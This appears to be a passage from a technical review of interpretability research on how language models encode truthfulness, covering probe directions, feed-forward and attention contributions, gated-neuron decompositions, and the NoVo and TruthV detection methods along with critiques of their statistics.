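A trained probe can partly avoid this variation by choosing a direction where it is small. With directions from the singular value decomposition, attention's average lead over the stream is 0.087. Using a trained probe only on the stream reduces that lead to 0.008, and in six models the probe does better than attention's contribution. Most of the lead seems to come from the simple method doing badly on a noisy stream. The comparison is inconclusive, though, because a trained probe might also improve the result for attention.

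In Gemma-2-2b-it, truthfulness is slightly easier to read from attention than from feed-forward blocks, but Galeone and colleagues found that feed-forward blocks contribute far more for invented entities.

### The flip after the peak layer

Vicidomini next projected the contributions of both blocks at different layers onto a single fixed direction, the one fitted to the stream after the peak layer. Dividing the gap between the projections of true and false sentences by the spread of the projections gives an effect size that can be compared across models.

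In thirteen of the fourteen models, the feed-forward block's effect size was positive at the peak layer and negative one layer later. In Qwen2.5-3B, for example, it fell from +0.68 to −1.25, and in Llama-3.2-3B from +0.49 to −1.26. Feed-forward blocks seemed to help build the truth signal up to the peak layer and then begin to undo it.

As a control, Vicidomini fitted new directions four and two layers before the peak and two layers after it. The sign flip moved with the layer where the direction was fitted, so it was not specific to the peak. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, directions fitted at layers 13, 15 and 17 all gave a positive feed-forward score at the layer where they were fitted (+0.61, +0.57 and +0.52) and a negative one at the next layer (−0.79, −0.82 and −0.73).

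The cause is that a direction fitted after a block contains that block's own output. Let G be the average difference between true and false sentences just before the feed-forward block, and F the average difference in what the block adds. If the truth direction is simply the average difference after the block, it is proportional to G + F, and the block's score along it is proportional to

F · (G + F) = F · G + |F|²

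The last term is always positive, so a block can write against the existing difference, with F · G below zero, and still appear to write towards truth. The singular value decomposition doesn't return exactly this average, but the block's output pulls the direction it does return in the same way. Testing on held-out sentences doesn't remove this effect, because the block produces F consistently, including on those sentences.

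Fitting the direction just before the feed-forward block removes the extra term. The next table compares the two methods at or next to the peak layer.

| Model | Feed-forward, direction fitted after the block | Feed-forward, direction fitted before it | Attention, direction fitted before the feed-forward block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.57 | −0.41 | +1.31 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.69 | −1.16 | +1.38 |
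| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.54 | −1.17 | +1.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.49 | −1.43 | +1.63 |
| Phi-2 | −0.06 | −0.71 | +1.18 |
| Granite-1b-a400m | +0.68 | −0.58 | +1.14 |
| Granite-3b-a800m | +0.47 | +0.47 | +1.12 |

In the four Qwen and Llama models, the feed-forward score changes from positive to negative. Vicidomini's general rule is that attention carries an existing truth direction forward, while the feed-forward block writes in the opposite direction.

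The table supports the feed-forward half of this rule well, but the attention half still has the problem the control was meant to remove, because the stream just before the feed-forward block already contains attention's contribution. The scores in the last column are therefore probably too high, although Vicidomini describes them as free of this effect. A fair test for attention needs a direction fitted at an earlier layer. Vicidomini reports that attention was also positive and the feed-forward block negative almost everywhere with such directions, so the signs seem to hold even if the sizes do not.

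Phi-2's attention and feed-forward blocks work in parallel from the same input, so the feed-forward block doesn't receive what attention has just added. Vicidomini predicted that the rule would fail in this model, but it held. The flip is absent, however, because the score isn't positive with a direction fitted after the block.

The two Granite models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks. Vicidomini expected them to behave like the other models, and attention did, but the feed-forward score was positive in the larger Granite model. Vicidomini suggests that the router may send the two sentences of a pair to different experts, so their difference mixes two functions. This explanation is untested, and it would account for a weaker score more easily than a reversed one.

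Two of Vicidomini's tables also disagree about Phi-2 and the larger Granite model, apparently by one layer. For Phi-2, one table gives a feed-forward score of −0.84 at the peak, while the other gives −0.06 there and −0.84 one layer later. The Granite scores are shifted in the same way. If the second table is right, Granite's feed-forward block still writes slightly towards truth one layer after the peak (+0.11), and only twelve of the fourteen models show the flip.

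### Switching off the blocks after the peak

A negative projection doesn't show that the feed-forward blocks make truth harder to read in later layers, so Vicidomini tested whether they do, using nine models. In each test, Vicidomini zeroed one kind of block in the three layers after the peak, then fitted a new direction and measured the stream's AUC at the end of the third layer.

The three layers lowered the AUC in all nine unmodified models, by between 0.038 and 0.174. Removing the layers' feed-forward blocks raised the AUC above the unmodified model's every time, by between 0.053 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.211 in TinyLlama. (The paper's text gives the smallest gain as 0.019, but its table lists AUCs of 0.793 and 0.846 for Qwen2.5-3B.) With those blocks removed, the AUC was also slightly higher after the three layers than before them, so attention alone seems to add to the signal. Removing attention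 instead lowered the AUC in eight models, by up to 0.147. In the larger Granite model, it rose by 0.011, well within the sampling error.

These results show that feed-forward blocks make truth harder to read in the layers after the peak, at least along a single direction. They don't show that the blocks write against truth, since adding unrelated variation would also lower the AUC. The blocks may also move the signal to another direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, zeroing them raised the AUC from 0.712 to 0.815 with a newly fitted direction, but only to 0.757 along the original one. (A finer intervention, on the up activations alone, also restored part of the signal.)

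Vicidomini therefore tried a narrower intervention, which removes only the part of the feed-forward contribution that lies along the truth direction v:

f ← f − (f · v)v

The AUC at a later layer rose in 17 of the 18 cases tested across six models. The mean gain was 0.014. As a control, Vicidomini removed a random direction instead, which never changed the AUC by more than 0.001.

The reported p-value of 0.000073 assumes that the 18 cases are independent, but they come from six models given the same kind of sentence. If each model counted as one case, six agreements out of six would give a p-value of 1/64, or about 0.016. The effect is probably real but, as Vicidomini says, far too small to explain most of the decline after the peak.

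The random control is also weak, like the random directions in Inference-Time Intervention. In a stream of 2,048 numbers, a random direction typically carries about one part in 2,000 of a block's output and is nearly perpendicular to v, so removing it should do almost nothing. A stricter control would remove another direction along which the block writes strongly. The intervention also removes both the gap between true and false sentences and the unrelated variation along v, and losing that variation could raise the AUC by itself.

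Vicidomini also did the reverse at the layer after the peak, keeping only the part of the feed-forward contribution along v and removing everything perpendicular to it. This lowered the later AUC by 0.021 in Qwen2.5-3B, 0.033 in OLMo-2-1B and 0.030 in TinyLlama, and had a neutral or slightly positive effect in the other three models. Adding a perpendicular vector can't change the projection onto v, so in the three models where AUC fell, later blocks must be using the perpendicular part to produce signal along v. The feed-forward blocks after the peak in those models therefore contribute to the later signal as well as weakening the present one.

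### Opposition to truth or to everything

Two studies of ordinary text suggest that the negative signs may have little to do with truth. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what different layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, the contributions of neighbouring layers pointed partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Attention blocks tended to reinforce one another, while feed-forward blocks opposed the preceding attention and feed-forward blocks. These signs match those in Vicidomini's rule, although the study used no true or false labels.

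The effect is also common at the kind of token where Vicidomini took measurements. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B opposed each other, using a cosine below −0.1 as the threshold. Punctuation marks, numbers and line breaks had some of the highest counts. A line break averaged 12.4, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability".

Patrawala and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes the wrong ones. If so, a block's opposition to a truth direction could still depend on content. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, argue for a simpler explanation. They removed the previous layer's contribution from a feed-forward block's input and measured how the block's output changed. In ten models with gated feed-forward blocks, the block opposed this contribution, but it opposed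 the same layer's contribution from a different token at least as strongly. On average, these blocks oppose a direction in their input by 15 to 46 percent of its size, although they amplify a fifth to a third of individual directions.

Such a general contraction could produce large negative effect sizes for truth. Suppose a block subtracts 20 percent of whatever lies along v. The gap between true and false sentences in its output is then a fifth of the gap in the stream, with the opposite sign, and the spread is also a fifth as large. The effect size is the gap divided by the spread, so it equals the stream's own effect size with the sign reversed. For the four Qwen and Llama models in the second table, the stream's AUCs correspond to effect sizes of roughly 0.7 to 1.3, so a uniform contraction would give feed-forward scores of about −0.7 to −1.3. Vicidomini measured −0.41 to −1.43. Shrinking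 every projection by the same proportion also leaves the order of the sentences unchanged, and therefore the AUC, which would explain why removing the opposing part had such a small effect.

The mixture-of-experts models also fit this account. Among their ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found the weakest opposition in OLMoE, a mixture of experts. They found none in gpt-oss-20b, another mixture of experts. But the two studies share only three models (Qwen2.5-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and TinyLlama), and Dam and Gopalakrishnan did not measure truth or include Gemma-2, OLMo-2 or Phi-2.

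The change that Poulis and colleagues observed is another possible explanation. If the layers around the peak remove the polarity-sensitive part of the signal and keep the general part, the blocks that do this will appear to write against truth on affirmative sentences, even though they are making the signal more general. Repeating Vicidomini's measurements on affirmative and negated pairs together would test this.

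Distinguishing a general contraction from a specific opposition to truth would require comparing v with directions for other properties that vary as strongly in the stream. Comparing v with a random direction, as Vicidomini does, isn't enough. The truth measurements also have no known independent replication, and they rest almost entirely on CounterFact and on models of no more than about 3 billion parameters.

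## Inside the blocks: gates, projections and normalisation

Removing the feed-forward blocks just after the peak layer makes truth easier to read. In gated models, which according to *Prox* (2026) include Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral, one can divide a block's effect between its gate activations g and its up activations u. The experiments suggested that the up activations make truth harder to read. Vicidomini had expected the gates to do this, by opening neurons that turn the residual stream towards predicting the next token.

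### Dividing a product between its factors

Take one neuron and one pair of sentences, with t marking the true sentence and f the false one. Let Δg be g_t − g_f and ḡ the average of the two, and define Δu and ū in the same way. Then g_t = ḡ + Δg/2 and g_f = ḡ − Δg/2, and likewise for u. Multiplying out the two products gives ḡū and ΔgΔu/4 in both, so these cancel in the subtraction and leave

g_t u_t − g_f u_f = Δg·ū + ḡ·Δu

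The first part is the gate term, and the second is the up term. Suppose g is 2 and u is 1 on the true sentence, while g is 1 and u is 3 on the false one. The neuron's activation is then 2 on the true sentence and 3 on the false one, a difference of −1. The gate term is 1 × 2 = +2, and the up term is 1.5 × (−2) = −3. Someone who looked only at the neuron's activation would see a small effect and miss two larger, opposing ones.

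Using averages is a reasonable convention. If we start from the false sentence and change one factor at a time, the gate effect is +3 and the up effect is −2. Changing both together adds a remainder of −2, which the formula splits equally between the two factors.

To get the result for a whole block, Vicidomini weights each neuron's two terms by the dot product of its value vector with the truth direction, then adds them up. The direction comes from the residual stream, so the method avoids fitting anything to thousands of neurons with only 250 sentence pairs. On real data, the identity held to about seven parts in a hundred million.

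SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron can strongly reverse its output only if the other factor, u, changes sign. A large up term may therefore be normal for any contrast between two sentences, whether or not the contrast concerns truth.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by comparing the direction that opens the gate, the direction that u reads and the direction that the neuron writes. "Depletion neurons", for example, remove the gate's direction from the residual stream. If a truth direction opened their gates, these neurons would write against it, but the classification uses only weights and no truth labels, so it does not test whether this happens.

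### Freezing one factor at a time

To test the factors causally, Vicidomini froze one at a time in the three layers after the peak. In one run, Vicidomini let the gates vary but replaced every neuron's u, at the period that ends each sentence, with its average over the true and false sentences of the pair. The averages came from an earlier, unmodified run. In a separate run, Vicidomini fixed the gates at their averages and let u vary.

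Freezing matches the identity closely. If both sentences get the same ū, the difference between their activations is Δg·ū, so only the gate term remains. Freezing g leaves only the up term. (In the second and third layers, the free factor also responds to the changes made earlier.)

The table shows how much each freeze raised the AUC at the end of the three layers, measured with a newly fitted truth direction. For comparison, the last column gives the gain from removing the feed-forward blocks completely, calculated from the AUCs in the earlier ablation experiment.

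| Model | AUC without changes | Gain from freezing g | Gain from freezing u | Gain from removing the blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.712 | +0.040 | +0.089 | +0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.793 | +0.008 | +0.064 | +0.053 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.551 | +0.028 | +0.123 | +0.193 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.740 | +0.056 | +0.122 | +0.107 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.555 | +0.045 | +0.114 | +0.109 |
| Gemma-2-2b | 0.765 | +0.032 | +0.068 | – |
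| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.574 | +0.113 | +0.103 | +0.211 |

In six of the seven models, freezing u recovered two to eight times as much signal as freezing g. The paper's text describes u as ahead in every model, but its table shows the reverse for TinyLlama. That difference is 0.010, less than half the sampling error of a single AUC, so TinyLlama is better described as a tie. It still has the largest gate effect of the seven. Because TinyLlama has the same architecture as the Llama models, Vicidomini suggests its different training data as the explanation.

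In three models, freezing u helped slightly more than removing the blocks. So not all of the block harms the signal, and the part that remains after the freeze may even help it. The comparison is rough, because the removal seems to have applied to every token and the freeze only to the period.

Gemma-2-2b is an odd case because its AUC rose across the three layers, from 0.715 to 0.765, which left no decline for the up activations to explain. The starting value is well below the 0.776 that the same paper gives for Gemma's peak layer, so the three layers may not have started at the peak.

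Averaging within a pair keeps the replacement close to values that the model produces. Vicidomini also argues that comparing the freeze of u with the freeze of g controls for general disruption, since both use the same procedure, and reports that the exact split gave the same result without any intervention. But the procedure doesn't remove the same amount of variation from each. If u differs more than g between any two similar sentences, freezing u also removes more variation unrelated to truth, which could raise the AUC by itself. Freezing u and g on pairs that differ in some other property would show whether the result is specific to truth.

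Vicidomini froze the gates at their average after SiLU, because averaging before SiLU reversed the result. Suppose a neuron's gate receives +2 on one sentence and −2 on the other. SiLU turns these into about 1.76 and −0.24, which average 0.76. Averaging first gives 0, and SiLU leaves 0 unchanged, so the neuron is off in both sentences. SiLU curves upwards between about −2.4 and 2.4, so for inputs in this range, averaging first always gives too low a value. It therefore turns neurons down as well as removing the difference between the sentences. Since removing feed-forward output raises the AUC, this probably made the gates look more important than they were.

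### Models in which the split fails

The identity holds only if each neuron has one g and one u and the block's output goes straight into the residual stream. Several of the fourteen models don't meet these conditions.

Gemma-2 also normalises each block's output. When Vicidomini recorded the outputs before this step, which works for Qwen and Llama, their sum differed from the actual change in the residual stream with a median relative error of 0.94, where recording nothing would give an error of 1. Recording after the normalisation reduced the error to less than one part in ten million. Recording at the wrong point is an easy mistake because the component named "post_attention_layernorm" normalises attention's output in Gemma-2 but the feed-forward block's input in Llama and Qwen.

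The extra step also adds a third term to the identity. Let P be the block's projection onto the truth direction before it is divided by the output's size, and let s be one over that size. Applying the identity for products again gives

s_t P_t − s_f P_f = s̄·ΔP + Δs·P̄

ΔP contains both the gate and up terms. The new term, Δs·P̄, appears when the block's raw output is larger for one sentence than for the other. Ablation is unaffected because a zero vector remains zero after normalisation. Freezing is less simple because the normalisation rescales a block's output if the freeze makes it smaller.

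Phi-2's feed-forward block has no gate. It multiplies the input by one matrix, applies a smooth function and multiplies the result by another matrix, so it has only one factor to measure.

In the two Granite models, each expert has its own g and u, so Δg and Δu are undefined when the router sends the two sentences of a pair to different experts. Vicidomini therefore reports no split for these models. One could apply the identity one level higher, with an expert's router weight as one factor and its output as the other. That would separate the effect of choosing different experts from the effect of the same experts responding differently, and might explain the larger Granite model's unusual feed-forward score.

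### Weight norms don't find the truth peak

All these measurements require running a model on labeled sentences. Vicidomini also tested whether the weights of the attention heads could locate the peak layer without any sentences.

In each head, the query and key projections determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value and output projections determine what it writes. The size of one matrix means little alone, because doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves the head's behaviour unchanged. The test therefore measured routing by ‖W_qᵀW_k‖ and writing by ‖W_oW_v‖, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Vicidomini scaled each measure by its median, then looked for the crossover, the first layer to begin a run of at least three layers in which the writing measure exceeded the routing measure.

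The idea came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the crossover was within two layers of the peak, but it did not hold up in the other three models.

| Model | Crossover layer | Peak layer | Crossover depth | Peak depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 15 | 61% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 | 16 | 67% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12 | 7 | 75% | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17 | 9 | 61% | 32% |

Vicidomini had predicted the failure for the Llama models before running them. The result is unsurprising, because these norms add up a head's strength in all directions, and truth may take up only one or two. A better test would measure how strongly each head can write along the truth direction, but finding that direction would again require labeled sentences.

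### A truth direction without a feed-forward block

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) built a model small enough to show how a truth direction can arise from its weights. The model has one attention head, one normalisation step and no feed-forward block.

They hypothesise that a model learns such a direction because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so detecting one falsehood helps it predict the text that follows. As evidence, they use news articles in which annotators marked how certain each event was. About 2.1 percent of events were marked as certainly false. In pairs of events from the same article, both were marked this way in 0.09 percent of cases, twice the rate expected by chance. However, this label covers events that an article says did not happen, rather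 than false statements by its writer, so the support for their hypothesis is indirect.

The training texts have four tokens, such as "France Paris Spain Madrid". With probability ρ, both cities are correct, and otherwise both are random. In the simplest version, every token has its own coordinate, and attention gives equal weight to the current token and all earlier ones. Training changes only one matrix, W, which serves as both the value and output projections.

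Let e be a token's input vector, and let o be the output direction that makes a token more probable as the next one. A(x) is the correct attribute for subject x, and S(y) is the subject to which attribute y belongs. Training leads approximately to

W e_x = −α₁e_x + β₁o_A(x)

W e_y = α₂e_S(y) − β₂o_y

where all four coefficients are positive. For "France", the matrix subtracts France and adds a prediction of Paris. For "Paris", it adds France and subtracts the prediction of Paris. If the coefficients are equal, "France Paris" therefore gives a sum of zero. For "France Madrid" nothing cancels, and the sum contains Spain, the prediction of Paris, minus France and minus the prediction of Madrid. In general, the squared length of the sum is greater for a false statement by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂.

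At this stage, the vectors for true and false statements differ in length, but there is no truth direction. For example, "France Paris" and "Spain Madrid" are true, while "France Madrid" and "Spain Paris" are false. Each statement's vector is the sum of a subject part and a city part, so the two true vectors add up to the same total as the two false ones. A linear score therefore cannot be above a cut-off for both true statements and below it for both false ones.

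Normalisation creates the direction by dividing the whole vector by its length. The vector also includes a marker for the token's position, which has the value 1 whatever the statement. With all coefficients equal to 1, the vector at the city has length √2 for a true statement and √3 for a false one. Division turns the marker into about 0.71 for true statements and 0.58 for false ones, and a single cut-off now separates them. (The paper's appendix leaves out a factor of one half from the averaging when it calculates these lengths, which changes the size of the gap but not the argument.)

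Several of the usual methods would miss this mechanism. Attention causes the difference but adds nothing along the position marker, so its projection onto this truth direction is zero for every statement. A linear probe on attention's output would also fail, although NoVo, which uses only the lengths of the heads' outputs, might succeed. Because normalisation comes after the blocks' outputs are added, splitting the residual stream exactly into each block's contribution doesn't always show where a truth direction comes from.

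The model also uses the signal to adjust its confidence in the next answer. After "France Paris Spain", the two contributions to Paris at least partly cancel, and Madrid gets the highest score. After a false statement about France, Paris and Madrid tie, so the model is less confident in Madrid. This lowers its loss, because a random city is likely to follow.

### Memorisation first, truth later

In the simplest version, W first learns to map subjects to their attributes, then to subtract the current token, and finally to map attributes back to their subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that three large training steps are enough to produce this structure in a simplified model without position markers. The proof requires normalisation, because most of the structure comes from normalisation's effect on the gradients.

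They then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 512 subjects, with 99 percent of the texts true. Within 1,000 batches, the model had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute even after a false statement. Truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples, and the model became less confident after false statements at about the same time. As in the simpler version, a probe could distinguish true from false after the normalisation step but did no better than guessing before it.

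The query and key projections, which set the attention weights, also affect whether the truth direction appears. With equal attention weights, it appeared even when all the training texts were true. When the model could learn its attention weights, the direction did not appear with only true texts, because the model learned to attend to the current token and ignore the earlier statement. Making 0.1 percent of the texts false was enough for the direction to appear, though it took longer.

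With more layers, the location varied between runs, even though the architecture and training data were identical. In four of the five models with three layers, the city token encoded whether the first statement was true, and the next layer copied this to the second subject. The fifth model did not do this.

### Tests in larger models

Ravfogel and colleagues next trained small transformers with feed-forward blocks on sentences from CounterFact, joined in pairs that were both true or both false. Again, memorisation came first, and the last layer had a nearly perfect truth signal by the end of training. Each model learned only one relation, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't show that one direction would cover several kinds of fact.

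The behavioural test on Llama-3-8B, which had ordinary training, used sentences about the languages people speak. Putting two false sentences before a new one, instead of two true ones, made the correct answer about 4.6 times less probable. Adding the difference between the average true and false activations at layer 11 tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. Both results fit the idea that the model tracks whether the preceding text is true, but neither shows whether the signal comes from the value matrices and normalisation.

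The most direct comparison with the small model uses Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released versions saved during training. Each input had four statements, and the probe predicted whether the text before the last statement was true.

| Training step | Correct completions | Probe AUC | Extra uncertainty after false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.383 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.467 | 0.005 |
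| 3,000 | 24.2% | 0.587 | 0.219 |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 0.754 | 0.355 |
| 80,000 | 82.2% | 0.799 | 0.419 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.831 | 0.518 |

The last column is the difference in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its predictions. This difference kept growing after memorisation slowed, as in the small model, but in the large model the truth signal grew alongside memorisation, with no sudden second phase. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest this is because training keeps introducing new facts to a large model. The AUC of 0.383 before any training is well below chance, so small changes between steps may be noise.

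They found no evidence that normalisation creates the truth signal in Pythia-6.9B, the one large model in which they looked for the mechanism. The signal grew gradually over many layers there, so that model seems to work differently from their small one. The small model shows that a truth direction can arise without a feed-forward block, and they present its mechanism as one possible mechanism among several.

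### Other work on single projections

Few studies link individual projections to truthfulness, and they measure different things. In *The Truth is in There*, Sharma, Ash and Misra (2023) compared each type of weight matrix in GPT-J, an older model whose feed-forward blocks have no gate. They split each matrix into components by singular value decomposition, kept only the largest and tested the model on CounterFact.

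Simplifying the query, key, value or output matrices had little effect. Simplifying the feed-forward matrices did harm in early layers but helped from about layer 20, especially for the matrix that widens the input. Changing a single layer raised the share of correct answers from 13.3 to 24.1 percent and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Before the change, the model often answered these questions with words such as "the" or "of". The small components, when used alone, produced such words or wrong answers of the right type. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) interprets the common words as likely continuations of the preceding word, which compete with the factual answer. This agrees with Vicidomini's finding that later feed-forward blocks weaken a truth signal. However, Sharma and colleagues measured the model's answers rather than its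 activations, and make no claim about where facts are stored.

Query projections can also serve as a place to steer. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, add a vector r to a head's query, which changes the score for token j by

λ(r · k_j)/√d

where k_j is the token's key, d is the length of the query and λ is the strength. Adding the same amount to every score leaves attention unchanged, so r matters only if it affects some tokens more than others. On TruthfulQA, the steering effect largely disappeared when they removed from r the directions that account for just 20 percent of the variation in the keys. The vector therefore makes answers more truthful by changing which tokens the model attends to, and the same change damages its reasoning. Their improved method blocks only shifts away from the most important tokens, which kept over 95 percent of the steering effect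 and reduced the damage by a factor of five to seven.

*LinEAS* (2025) instead steers the outputs of normalisation steps, which raised accuracy on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions by up to about 5 points. Trained edits can also work at unrelated heads, so a successful edit to queries or normalisation outputs is weak evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Two studies measure how well queries match keys, without changing the match. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) uses this measure to choose answers to multiple-choice questions, and the useful heads in LLaMA-3.1-8B were all in the middle layers. In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) test whether a statement follows from given premises, which may be made up. They score the words "true" and "false" by taking the dot product of the query at each word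 and the key at the end of the statement, and choose the word with the higher score.

The best heads were more accurate than the model's own answers on the type of puzzle used to select them, but their accuracy varied on other types. One head in Qwen2.5-1.5B scored between 71 and 80 percent on a second set of puzzles, compared with about 62 to 65 percent for the model itself. On a third set, the same head scored between 24 and 45 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the change from true/false to yes/no questions may explain the drop. If so, the head's score depends on the answer words as well as on logic.

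Many newer models also make it harder to assign these projections to single heads. *Localizing Lying in Llama* explains that in Llama-2-70b-chat, each head has its own queries, but groups of heads share keys and values. Editing a key or value projection therefore affects several heads at once, while editing a query can still target just one.

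## Single value vectors in the feed-forward block: TruthV

*NoVo* (Ho, Liang and colleagues, 2025), short for Norm Voting, uses the lengths of attention heads' output vectors to answer multiple-choice questions without training a probe. The model reads the question with each candidate answer in a separate run, and NoVo records the length of every head's vector at the last token, before the output projection. Some heads tend to produce their longest vector for the correct answer, and others their shortest.

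Ho and colleagues find these heads by scoring every head under both rules on 30 labelled questions and keeping the better rule for each head. Heads at or above the 85th percentile of accuracy get one vote each, and the answer with the most votes wins. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, this method scored 78.1 percent on the version of TruthfulQA with one correct answer per question, compared with 53.9 percent for picking the model's most probable answer. The best single head scored 69.8 percent and the average head 37.3 percent. The 30 questions came from a set of easy science questions, so the selection did not use TruthfulQA.

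The lengths also depend on how the text ends. Deleting the final period lowered accuracy by 25 points on TruthfulQA and by 35 on QASC, a set of science questions with eight options each.

A vector's length also leaves out its direction. For example, (3, 4) and (−3, −4) point in opposite directions, but both have length 5. In *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors*, Liu and colleagues (a different team from the one that pooled heads across data sets) object that NoVo, which uses only lengths, can't show which directions respond to truthful text. Their method, TruthV, instead examines single neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Because these neurons are not part of attention heads, TruthV doesn't examine the directions inside a head.

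### The feed-forward block as a memory

The choice of neurons rests on an older idea, that a feed-forward block works like a memory. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, tested it on a 16-layer model without gates, where

f = Σᵢ ReLU(x · kᵢ)vᵢ

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, the key kᵢ is a row of the first weight matrix, and vᵢ is the neuron's value vector. On this reading, kᵢ detects a pattern in the text so far, and vᵢ makes the words that usually follow that pattern more likely.

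The researchers sampled 160 keys and collected the 25 training passages that activated each one most strongly. Annotators found at least one pattern for every key, such as passages about television shows, though three matching passages were enough to count as a pattern. In the upper layers, the word that a value vector scored highest was the actual next word of its key's strongest passage in up to 3.5 percent of cases, compared with 0.0004 percent for random choice. Keys and values are therefore linked, but a single key-value pair usually does not determine the block's output. In at least 68 percent of examples, the block's highest-scoring word was not the highest-scoring word of any of its value vectors.

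Gated blocks fit the picture less neatly, because each neuron reads its input along two directions, one for the gate and one for u, and so has no single key. (Some newer papers, including the one on TruthV and *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), use "key" for the activation itself.)

### One vote per neuron

TruthV applies NoVo's procedure to the activations of neurons. For each candidate answer, it computes every neuron's activation, gᵢuᵢ, at the last token. Each neuron then votes for the answer that gives it the highest activation under the "argmax" rule, or the lowest under the "argmin" rule. Liu and colleagues score every neuron on 30 labelled questions, keep the most accurate 0.1 percent, and take a majority vote. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has the same dimensions as LLaMA-7B, 0.1 percent is 352 neurons. Despite the paper's title,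 the vote uses only the numbers that scale the value vectors, not the vectors themselves.

The argmax and argmin rules do almost equally well. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, a panel of argmax neurons averaged 66.0 percent over ten data sets and a panel of argmin neurons 65.7 percent. An exact symmetry of gated blocks, described in *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), explains this similarity more simply than Liu and colleagues' view that the rules reflect two complementary patterns of activation. Multiplying a neuron's up weights by some number and dividing its value vector by the same number leaves the block's output unchanged. If the number is −1, the neuron's highest activation becomes its lowest. Whether a neuron follows the argmax or the argmin rule is therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect one kind to be much more common.

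### Comparison with NoVo

The next table gives the accuracy of the argmax rule, in percent, for seven models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. The averages cover the ten data sets of NoVo's benchmark. The baseline picks the most probable answer.

| Model | Baseline, average | NoVo, average | TruthV, average | NoVo, TruthfulQA | TruthV, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 49.3 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
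| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 46.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 52.1 | 71.9 | 78.4 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 44.2 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

TruthV has the best average in every model, 6 to 10 points ahead of NoVo. It loses to NoVo or the baseline in 11 of the 70 combinations of model and data set. Five of these losses are on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a set of yes-or-no questions, and four are in Llama-3.2-3B. The paper's text reports a win on every data set for the three largest models, but its table shows one loss for each.

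On TruthfulQA, TruthV leads NoVo by less than 2 points on average. Most of the other nine data sets don't test truth about the world. In SWAG and HellaSwag, for example, the task is to pick the most likely next event, and the CICERO questions are about conversations. Liu and colleagues count the correct answer as truthful in all of them, so the ten-set average measures how well the neurons pick correct answers in general.

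The comparison doesn't show that smaller units are better, either, because TruthV and NoVo differ in more than unit size. TruthV uses a different kind of block, votes with a signed number instead of a length, and has hundreds of times as many candidates to choose from. Voting with signed projections from each head would separate the effects of some of these differences.

Liu and colleagues also combined TruthV with NoVo in Gemma-2-2B-it, which was less accurate than using TruthV alone. On QASC, no weighting of the two methods did better than TruthV. But NoVo scores only 52 percent on QASC, compared with 74 percent for TruthV, so it would be hard for NoVo to add anything there.

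TruthV also scored highest on two other benchmarks, AdvGLUE (language tasks with misleading wording) and HaluEval (hallucinated text). On AdvGLUE, the most-probable-answer baseline is nearly useless as a comparison because its scores are identical across all four models on three of the six tasks, which suggests that it always chose the same label. The only meaningful comparison on AdvGLUE is with NoVo, which TruthV beat by about 14 to 17 points on average.

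### Thirty questions and 352,256 candidates

Choosing among so many neurons with so few questions invites false hits. Suppose that each question has two options and that a neuron has nothing to do with the answer. Its chance of getting at least 25 of 30 right is

(142,506 + 27,405 + 4,060 + 435 + 30 + 1) / 2³⁰ ≈ 0.00016

where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 25, 26, 27, 28, 29 and 30 right. Among 352,256 such neurons, about 57 would score this high by luck. About 250 would get at least 24 right and about 920 at least 23. Even if no neuron in the model carried any signal, TruthV could therefore fill its panel of 352 with neurons that were right at least 77 percent of the time on the selection questions. On new questions, they would do no better than a coin.

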